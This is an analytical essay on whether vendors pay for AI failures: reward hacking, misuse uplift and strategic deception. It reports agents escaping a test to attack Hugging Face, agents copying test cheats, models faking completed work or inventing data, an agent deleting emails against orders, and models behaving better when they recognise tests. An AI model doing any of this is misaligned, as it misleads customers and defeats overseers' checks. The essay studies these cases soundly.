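Outsiders sometimes discover reward hacking quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face was a technology company with good reason to investigate an intrusion, and OpenAI had records of its own agents.

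A shortcut hidden in a customer's program attracts much less attention. Suppose the online shop's tests cover sales tax in three states, and the model writes a function with the right rates for those three that charges 8% everywhere else. The function works until the shop starts selling in a fourth state eight months later. A programmer then notices the mistake and finds in the project's history the name of the colleague who approved the change. That colleague may have edited the model's code, or may have told the model only to make the tests pass, and probably hasn't kept the prompt. The person who wrote such narrow tests is also partly to blame.

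By then the vendor will probably also have replaced the model. A customer who discovered in December 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had special-cased a function in June would be complaining about a model two versions old, and Anthropic could reasonably answer that the new one was better. The customer might even use the new model for the repair, and the vendor would then earn money from fixing its earlier model's failure.

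Delay therefore helps the vendor mainly because evidence linking the vendor to the fault is lost. In the penalty formula, an eight-month delay at a discount rate of 30% a year reduces the vendor's expected loss by only 18%. If the chance of tracing the fault to the right vendor also falls from 90% to 10% over those eight months, the total reduction is about 91%.

The Redwood researcher's examples involve much shorter delays. In one, Opus set up some new computers with a script that reported errors, but told the researcher that the job was done. The researcher discovered the problem when trying to use the computers, and could still return to the conversation and ask the model what had gone wrong. Most people who inherit a program from a colleague can't do this because they don't have the original conversation.

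Tracing a shortcut is harder still when many agents share the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. After seeing a successful cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier work, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record.

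Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that followed still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a company combined agents from two vendors, one vendor's agent could introduce a cheat and the other's could copy it into the finished program. The customer might then blame the second vendor, or blame neither because so many agents had worked on the code.

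### Checking software and checking advice

Running another test on a program takes very little effort, so anyone who suspected the sales tax function could try it on a $250 order. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could easily cheat on by hard-coding answers or editing the test files. It checked for cheating with extra tests that the agents had not seen, a language model judge, and automatic detection of changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the extra tests added little.

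This result is more encouraging than the Redwood researcher's experience with AI reviewers, probably because the work was different. A short programming problem has a definite answer, and a judge can recognize a hard-coded answer by reading the code. On a large project with vague requirements, the reviewer may have to rely on the write-up to learn what the program was supposed to do.

Research and strategy are even harder to check, because often nobody has an answer to compare the work with. *Reward Hacking* lists fabricated input data and citations of sources the model had not consulted among the behaviors that Anthropic observed. These resemble the sales tax function, since the work looks complete but was not done. But a cited source may be real, and the claim attached to it may be true. To find out that the model never opened the source, the reader needs the model's logs or has to repeat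 the research.

Redoing a model's work to check it may not be worth the money. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 4% of jobs and a check always finds it in time. For a piece of software where a shortcut would cause $500 of damage, a check saves $20 on average, so a company that can run one for $1 should do so. For a market analysis where a shortcut would cause $50,000 of damage, a check saves $2,000 on average. If the only reliable check is to pay an analyst $5,000 to redo the work, the company does better to skip it and accept the risk, even though the shortcut would do a hundred times as much damage as the one in the software.

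The Redwood researcher reports that models often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that a program cannot grade. The researcher expects this behavior to persist longest where human experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. A company that buys strategic advice from a model is in this position. If it enters a new market based on an analysis that skipped the main competitor, and the venture fails two years later, it can blame the economy, its managers or bad luck. It may have no reason to reread the report or check which model wrote it.

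## Misuse uplift, where the harm falls on people who are not customers

A company that acts on a careless market analysis from a vendor's model is a customer, and it can stop paying if it ever finds out what went wrong. But when a fraudster uses a model to help take someone's savings, the victim may never have used the model. In that case the customer is the fraudster, for whom the product worked well.

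### With the model and without it

Misuse uplift is how much more harm malicious people do with the model than they would without it, all else being equal. Suppose 1,000 people attempt fraud in a year. If 20 would succeed with search engines, books and their own skill, and 30 succeed when they can also use the model, the uplift is 10 successful frauds, or a ratio of 1.5. The model may have helped all 30, but 20 would have succeeded without it.

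A harmful answer can therefore provide no uplift, for example if the first page of a web search gives the same information. Uplift also depends on which other models are available. A fraudster who loses access to one vendor's model can switch to another's, so the uplift from a single model may be small even when the uplift from AI as a whole is large.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the model. A fraud victim knows about the loss and may learn that the fraudster used AI, but cannot tell whether the fraud would otherwise have failed. Hallucinations are easier to judge, because a citation to a nonexistent court case is wrong regardless of what the lawyer would have written without ChatGPT.

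### A cost outside the sale

A negative externality is a cost that a transaction imposes on someone who took no part in it. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbors' laundry. The factory and its customers agree on a price that doesn't cover rewashing the laundry.

In a hypothetical example, a fraudster pays $20 for a month's subscription to an AI model, which costs the vendor $5 to provide, and uses it to steal $50,000. The vendor is $15 better off and the fraudster nearly $50,000 better off, so both would repeat the deal. The victims would have paid the vendor far more than $15 to refuse the sale, but they did not know they would be the victims. The vendor's sales figures also make weaker filters look better, because a fraudster whom the filter blocks may cancel, as may innocent customers who complain about strict filters, while a fraudster whom it misses renews.

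Honest customers cannot easily correct this through what they buy. Suppose better safeguards at one vendor would cost $2 million a year and prevent $10 million a year of fraud, spread evenly over 10,000 companies. Each company would save $1,000 a year, even if it bought from a rival or did not use AI. So no company has a reason to pay extra for the safer vendor's model, although the safeguards are worth five times what they cost. By contrast, a company that pays more for a model that hallucinates less gets better answers.

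### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic itself noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It published its account on November 13. Anthropic did not say in the announcement when the campaign had begun, so the ten days cover only the part that took place during its investigation.

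Anthropic could trace the campaign because it had records of its users' activity. The targets had no such records, and some may have learned that a model was involved only because Anthropic told them. But Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, not any other models the attackers might have used. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such a group presumably had skilled hackers already, so the case is clear evidence of misuse but weaker evidence of how much uplift Claude provided.

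There is little sign that the disclosure hurt Anthropic commercially. The next day, Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as a $183 billion company that said it had thwarted an attack. In the announcement, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defense, and it advised security teams to try AI in their work. Five months later, Amazon Web Services and other large companies joined a security program built around a new Anthropic model. None of this is sales data, and some customers may have left quietly.

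Anthropic also made the case public. It would probably have faced even less criticism if it had banned the accounts and kept quiet. A vendor that cared only about market feedback would have little reason to look for misuse, since each discovery takes staff time, removes a paying customer and gives the public a reason to blame the vendor.

Anthropic has continued to look for misuse. Malpedia, an online library of research on malicious software, links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 separately numbered groups, but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

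### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can estimate uplift by giving a model to some people but not others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial that ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to the misuse of biology. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

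On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur about three times in four. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks taken separately, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through a task, even when they did not finish it.

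Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered people's chance of success or more than doubled it. The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

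The trial does not show how dangerous today's models are. It tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. However, they gave participants an equipped laboratory, which a malicious novice would first have to set up.

The participants' opinions were a poor measure of uplift. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. If a model's users cannot tell how much it helped them, a victim is unlikely to be able to tell either.

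### One attack in three

Suppose a country suffers two successful attacks of some kind each year without AI and three with it. Nothing about the three attacks need reveal which one was extra. The chance that any given attack was due to AI is therefore

(3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3.

More generally, if AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by R, the chance that it caused a particular one is (R − 1)/R. In an ordinary civil case, the victim has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, the victim can do so only if R is greater than 2.

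For each of the three victims in the example, the chance that AI caused the attack is one in three, so all three lose. If each suffered $30 million of damage, AI caused $30 million of harm in total and its vendor pays nothing. If attacks had instead risen from two to five, the chance would be 60% and all five victims could win. The vendor would then pay $150 million, although AI had caused only $90 million of the harm. A court could get the total right by multiplying each victim's damage by the probability, which would give each victim $10 million in the first case, but that would depart from the usual rule.

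The formula gives about 30% for the estimate from Hong and colleagues and 62% for the top of their interval. At the bottom of the interval, AI would not have caused any successes. Even if a court accepted laboratory tasks as a stand-in for attacks, these results would not show whether the true figure is above or below 50%.

Counting real attacks is not much better when they are rare. If attacks happened independently at a constant rate of two a year, about one year in three would have three or more. A rise from two to three in a single year is therefore weak evidence that the rate has changed.

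Records of which attackers used AI can help. If only two of the three did, the extra attack must be one of those two, and the probability for each of their victims rises to one half, which is still not "more likely than not". If only one attacker used AI, the victim of that attack has a strong case.

Such records are often missing or incomplete. Users can run downloadable models on their own computers, so the developer has no logs to search and no account to close. An attacker may also combine several models, leaving each vendor with records of only part of the work. Suppose three vendors' models were each good enough on their own for an attack. Each vendor can then truthfully say that its model made no difference, even though the attack would have failed if none of the three had been available.

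### Years without a disaster

The worst kinds of misuse may be so rare that a vendor's record is weak evidence of how good its safeguards are. One vendor might face 100 serious attempts a year and stop 99.9% of them, while another has no safeguards but faces only one attempt every ten years on average, which succeeds. Both can expect one disaster per decade, and both have about a 37% chance of getting through ten years without one, so customers and investors cannot tell them apart from their records. If the second vendor also faced 100 attempts a year, it would have 100 disasters a year, compared with the first vendor's one per decade.

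The vendors themselves can learn more by counting the attempts their filters block and by hiring people to attack their safeguards. But a manager who wants to save money may find the clean record more persuasive. If cutting the safeguards budget raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 3% a year, there is still an 86% chance that no disaster happens in the next five years, and the savings show up in every annual budget.

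### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

Vendors nevertheless spend heavily on preventing misuse. In the clearest example, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to sell its most capable model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company gave access only to a consortium of technology companies, through a program called Project Glasswing. In the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. The partners were to find and fix as many vulnerabilities as they could before that happened.

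According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card (a technical description) without putting the model on sale. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, reported that the model's access program covered about 50 organizations and included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits cost a vendor less than their face value, and Anthropic did not give up the sales for long. Nine weeks later it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

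Conviction is one possible motive. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company that puts safety first, and no wave of customer complaints forced it to do so. Critics doubt that it always acts on its convictions. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft law the company had circulated in Congress put its business interests ahead of safety.

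Existing regulation is a weaker explanation. According to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, American AI safety laws don't create a body that can evaluate a model and stop its release, and they mostly leave liability unchanged. Under California's SB 53, developers are responsible for misuse only if the catastrophic risk was foreseeable. Anthropic may have feared harsher action. The export controls on Fable 5 that June showed what a government could do, but they came two months after the decision.

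A reputation for caution may also help a company win government work. Axios reported that Anthropic would deploy the less restricted Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. This shows that Anthropic's caution was compatible with government business, but not that it led to that business.

Fear of a single large scandal could have been enough reason to delay an unrestricted release. Suppose that such a release had a 2% chance of leading to a disaster that would cost the vendor $5 billion. The expected loss would be $100 million, so the vendor should wait if nine weeks of delay costs it less than that. A vendor also faces the greatest risk of blame when its model is ahead of all others. If no other model could have found the vulnerability used in an attack, people will immediately suspect the leader, and the chance that its model caused the attack is close to 1. Once rivals catch up,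 the attacker could have used any of several models, so the leader faces much less risk of blame.

Moral conviction or fear of scandal could explain the restriction, but a vendor that feared only scandal would do little about small frauds that nobody could trace to it. Anthropic has published cases that outsiders would have struggled to trace, which is some evidence of conviction, although such reports also advertise its vigilance to customers who worry about security. Anthropic's behavior is a poor guide to what other vendors would do, especially those that release downloadable models and cannot withdraw them.

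### Proposals to let victims sue

Lawmakers could turn the externality into a cost for the vendor by making the vendor pay the victims. LawAI, a legal research institute, defended strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. To the objection that this would inhibit innovation, LawAI replied in a commentary on an earlier California bill that developers would pay only for the harm they cause.

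The idea gained support in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents attacked other organizations without being told to, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules, but that experts were not sure American law covered such agents. Europe has a similar gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discussed renewed calls for liability rules there after the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn.

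Some American proposals seem to cover misuse. On September 30, several senators called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models that are misused (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, disagreed with much of his own party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). In the House, Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

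The draft SAFE AI Act is broader, and its backers include one Republican. The announcement of its outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), included plans for mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but did not mention liability to victims. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

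This wording fits the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered, but it fits misuse less well. In the espionage campaign, the attackers intended what Claude did, although Anthropic did not. The victims might be able to sue Anthropic if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, but not if it means that the model did something its user had not asked for. The second reading seems more natural for a rule about what models do on their own, so the draft probably excludes most misuse.

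The Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), goes further. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their most advanced models, with no exception for misuse. Developers of downloadable models would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of release. Victims would have six years to sue after they discovered the injury or should have discovered it, so a long delay in discovery would not by itself protect the vendor. But the bill covers only very large harms, such as 100 deaths, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Most fraud and data theft would fall far below these thresholds.

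The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a summary of the bill that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a developer's laboratory. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. The bill also makes developers share liability if one of them built on another's model. It has no similar rule for attacks that used several unrelated models, so a victim who could show only a one-in-three chance that a particular model caused the harm would still lose.

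## Strategic deception, where silence is weak evidence of safety

In strategic deception, the model pursues an aim that nobody gave it, so the customer is among the people misled. The vendor's staff may not know about the deception either. When a fraudster misuses a model, by contrast, the fraudster knows what the model is doing, even if the victim does not.

Researchers often call strategic deception "scheming". *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the model's developer or deployer wants. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a scheming model to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and then hides the evidence. To an outsider, the trader seems as law-abiding as an honest colleague and better at the job.

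### Error, overstatement and deception

Suppose a model reports to a company that it has deleted an old copy of the customer records, but the copy still exists. The model may have deleted the wrong folder. The deletion may have failed, and the model may have left this out because reports of success had earned higher scores in training. Or the model may have kept the copy for a purpose of its own and reported the deletion so that nobody would look.

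The company reads the same false sentence whether the model made a mistake, overstated its work or is strategically deceiving the company. The sentence is strategic deception only if it serves an aim the company did not give the model and hides what the model is doing. A follow-up question may help tell these apart. A model that made a mistake will probably find it on checking, and one that overstated its work will often admit this when asked, but a strategic deceiver has a reason to lie again.

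Real cases of possible deception can be hard to classify, even for someone who has the full record. The Redwood Research researcher who described unflagged shortcuts in coding attributed them to habits learned in training, and did not think they reflected coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. The researcher reported not having seen Anthropic's models lie directly and in an obviously intentional way, but also described a model that sometimes certified that it had completed a checklist when it had not, and called this clearly a lie.

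The visibility of other failures depends mainly on what users know and whether they have a reason to check. An invented court case, for example, doesn't become harder to detect when a lawyer checks for it. But a model that deceives strategically acts to hide its deception, and the better it hides it, the less market feedback reaches the vendor. OpenAI observes that many machine learning problems fade as models improve, but expects scheming to become more dangerous. In the penalty formula, v would then fall while the possible harm grew.

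### What users posted on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organization, looked for evidence of scheming in ordinary use because critics had objected that laboratory tests were artificial and sometimes encouraged the behavior they were meant to detect. They searched X for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI together with a sign of scheming or alarm. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared chat.

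A cheap language model first discarded clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including any screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those describing the same event.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
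| Separate incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behavior that looked misaligned or covert and for which a mundane explanation was less plausible. An incident could still score 5 if the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or the source was somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The highest-scoring incident, at 8, began when an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this. The agent was trying to pressure Shambaugh into accepting its code, but it did so in public, so the incident is a better example of aggression than of concealment.

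Other incidents did involve deception. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, told a user over several months that human teams were reviewing the user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia. It gave ticket numbers and waiting times but had no access to any such review system. Another agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. A third repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a program and invented data to support the claim, "so you'd stop being angry". All three were apparently trying to seem helpful or competent, which is closer to overstatement than to a hidden long-term plan.

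Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic case, and most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. Some losses were serious, such as the deletion of a system that held two and a half years of students' work and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. But they acknowledge that the worst incidents may have happened because a model misunderstood its instructions or failed to foresee the consequences.

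### Why the count rose

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening, their measure of how much people were discussing scheming, rose only 1.7-fold. Posts reacting negatively to AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More talk about scheming therefore cannot easily explain the whole increase.

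More use of agents could explain the rise in incidents. Several new models and tools for agents came out during those five months. If people gave agents five times as many jobs and the share that went wrong stayed the same, incidents would also rise fivefold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not know how many jobs there were, so they cannot calculate a rate. They list more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to scheme as possible causes, but do not claim to have separated their effects.

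The Centre still counts incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reported 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. Eastern Eye noted that the incidents ranged from minor rule-breaking to lying to users and bypassing safeguards.

If the Observatory still counts the same way, June's total was half of the 319 incidents in the month to March 12. A model's tendency to deceive is unlikely to halve and then double within a few months. Publicity and changes in how people use agents probably explain much of the change. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public in July and may have made other users more willing to post.

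### What the count leaves out

An incident enters the count only if a user notices it, recognizes that something is wrong and posts the evidence on X. Programmers often cannot share their employers' material, and people who use chatbots for health or schoolwork may be less likely than software developers to discuss them on X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data. The count systematically misses successful strategic deception, because a deceived user would not know there was anything to post.

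Disobedience is much easier to notice when the agent doesn't hide it. Many of the 698 incidents involved an agent that openly ignored an instruction, because an incident qualified if it showed either misalignment or covertness. In the most widely shared incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. This one incident accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Such cases may be warning signs, since a model that disregards instructions might later learn to hide it, but they are poor evidence of how much concealment already exists.

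Some of the 698 reports may not be genuine. People can fake screenshots or leave out the instructions that provoked a strange answer. The researchers told the scoring model to assume a mundane error when in doubt and to penalize jokes and promotions, but they did not verify every report. They also advise caution when the main evidence is a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

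The scoring is also uncertain. On 52 posts that two experts also scored, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is slightly higher than the 0.70 between the two experts. But only 895 of the 183,420 screened posts, about one in 200, reached a score of 5. If the model wrongly gave 0.25% of the screened posts a score that high, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms. A sample of 52 is far too small to rule out an error rate that low.

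Vendors could measure deception better because they have records of conversations that nobody posts. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposed monitoring models in ordinary use, both by customers and inside AI companies, in ways that protect privacy. With such records, a vendor could calculate the share of jobs that involved deception without depending on users to notice it, though the vendor would still have to recognize the deception in the records.

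Public posts can still put pressure on vendors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a case involving Replit, which sells a coding agent. The case attracted so much attention on X that Replit had to update the product. Market feedback seems able to reach this kind of behavior once a user has caught it.

### The tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research

Researchers can use laboratory tests to look for deception that users would miss. In September 2025, OpenAI reported on tests for covert actions that it had run with Apollo Research, an organization that studies scheming. They defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, and found them in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in leading models from Google and Anthropic.

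The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The main principle prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to report violations, and to refuse the task and alert someone if it could not comply. To check that the models had not just memorized the training examples, different researchers separately built the tests, which covered more than 180 simulated situations.

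Training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction. Some rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also tested the models on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, falsely claim to have improved a user's code. Training reduced deception there only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions against comparing this result directly with the others because it measured deception differently, and says it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

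One possible reason is that models sometimes recognize a test. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning to remove the thought that the situation might be a test, covert actions became more common. Adding that thought made them less common. The models also recognized tests more often after the training, and ordinary training to make models more capable had a similar effect.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model acts covertly in 13% of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes no tests at first, its measured rate is 13%. If training then did nothing except teach it to recognize 97% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.4%, but the model would deceive customers as often as before. The trained models did cite the principles in their reasoning, which suggests that training changed more than their ability to spot tests,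 but the two percentages alone cannot show how much more.

Training might also teach a model to hide its deception better instead of stopping it. OpenAI warns that the two outcomes look the same from the outside. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine why the model acted as it did, and for now they rely mainly on its written reasoning. OpenAI urges developers to keep that reasoning readable and not to train models to make it look good.

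In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had no evidence that models then in public use could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. Those models had little opportunity to do so, and their most common deceptions were simple, such as pretending to have finished a task.

### A test that reached a real person

By the summer of 2026, models had more opportunity to act outside the scope of a test. Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the Institute tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

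In the clearest case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive a maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code, then tried to make its earlier actions look harmless. Nobody had specifically told it to do this. The maintainer rejected the code, and the Institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The Institute had no dedicated system for watching the test as it ran, and discovered the problem because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Most customers presumably have less monitoring than a government laboratory.

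The conditions were unusual because the Institute had switched off the vendors' cybersecurity filters to see what the models could do and had set up some of the instructions incorrectly. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees the behavior as reward hacking, an old problem in machine learning: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can distract from the human decisions that made the incident possible.

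Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is more worried because the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorized, and models from several companies have behaved similarly. According to Scientific American, he thinks AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this but still can't. If he is right, market feedback already penalizes the behavior that people notice, but vendors don't yet know how to remove it. Stronger incentives might then lead to more research without producing a solution soon.

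Mitchell and Hobbhahn disagree mainly about how to describe what the agents did. Even on Mitchell's reading, a real person received deceptive messages. But the agent was pursuing a version of the task it had been given, so the case is weaker evidence that a model would form a separate goal and hide it for months.

### What to infer when nobody reports anything

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model deceives strategically, and customers use it for six months without reporting any deception. The more likely it is that they would have reported nothing even if the model were deceptive, the less reassuring the lack of reports is.

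Call that probability s, and assume for now that an honest model would never produce a report. Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence, gives

chance of deception after silence = 0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8).

For a skilled deceiver that would leave no reports 90% of the time, s is 0.9, and seeing no reports lowers the chance that the model is deceptive only from 20% to about 18%. For a clumsy deceiver that would leave none 5% of the time, s is 0.05, and the chance falls to about 1%.

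Usually nobody knows how skilled a deceptive model would be. The next table divides the original 20% equally between the two kinds.

| The model is | Before | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 89.4% |
| A clumsy deceiver | 10% | 0.6% |
| A skilled deceiver | 10% | 10.1% |

The total chance of deception has almost halved, but the chance of skilled deception has risen very slightly. Customers have good evidence that the model is not a clumsy deceiver, but almost no evidence about whether it is a skilled one, which could do more damage.

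A longer silence is stronger evidence of safety if each month brings a new chance of discovery. Suppose a skilled deceiver has an independent 10% chance of exposure each month. After a year without reports, the chance that the model deceives would fall from 20% to under 7%. But if it deceives only about things its users never check, the later months add little to what users learned in the first.

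False alarms make silence even less informative, because users sometimes mistake an ordinary error for a lie and report it. If an honest model and a skilled deceiver each had a 10% chance of being reported for lying, silence would be equally likely from both, and the chance of skilled deception would stay at 20%.

Redwood Research makes the same point with two imaginary places. In Easyland, AI systems are not scheming and alignment has turned out to be fairly easy. In Lurkville, they are scheming but waiting, and nobody has caught them. Because "if schemers avoid getting caught, Lurkville looks like Easyland," people could tell that they lived in Easyland only if they were confident that their AI systems were not capable of scheming without getting caught.

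### The case that today's models are too clumsy

Skeptics think this confidence is justified for present models. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that models are not yet smart enough to hide scheming in their written reasoning unless developers train them to, and that nobody has observed them scheming to take over the world. On this view, s is closer to 5% than to 90%, and the lack of reports is strong evidence of safety.

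The incidents found so far offer some support. Of the 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involved both exceeding the task and some deception, but none of the agents erased the logs. The deceptions that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X were also often crude, and in several the model confessed when its user confronted it.

A list of detected incidents cannot include a deception that nobody detected, so the absence of perfect concealment from the list proves little. Near misses give skeptics a better argument. Skill at deception probably varies between attempts, so if many attempts had succeeded completely, many others should have almost succeeded. Only five of the 44 cases might have survived closer review, which counts against a large number of hidden successes, although investigators may also be less likely to find near misses.

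Redwood's researcher also regards scheming as less likely with current models, partly because they do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. But the researcher expects this to change, probably before AI can fully automate AI research. If models then reason in a form that people can't read, or share memories that people can't inspect, the researcher would worry much more about both caught and uncaught schemers. *Alignment is not solved* similarly warns that people can still read and understand what models produce, but many current safety methods will not work in the same way once models act in ways that people no longer understand.

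Suppose a vendor replaces a model that could deceive only clumsily with one that could deceive well, and nobody reports deception by either. If each model initially had a 20% chance of being deceptive, the lack of reports would lower that to about 1% for the old model but only to about 18% for the new one. An audit that could expose 70% of skilled deceivers would, if it found nothing, lower the new model's chance from 20% to about 7%. The vendor would have to pay for that audit even though no one had complained.

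## Rating the six failures on one scale

A blocked question about mitochondria brings complaints almost immediately, but no customer has asked the vendor to spend money on an audit for hidden deception. The ratings below cover all six failures. The letter after each entry grades the evidence: A for a measurement from real use, B for tests, surveys or individual cases, and C for a judgment without direct data.

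Grade A evidence on attributability is especially scarce. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, provide some for misuse. They gathered 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 in which AI had contributed to harm, and used language models to identify the organizations that had supplied or deployed each system. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use (45%), no such organization appeared in the records. The true share is probably higher, because the incidents came from public databases that rely on news coverage and omit cases that no journalist connected with AI.

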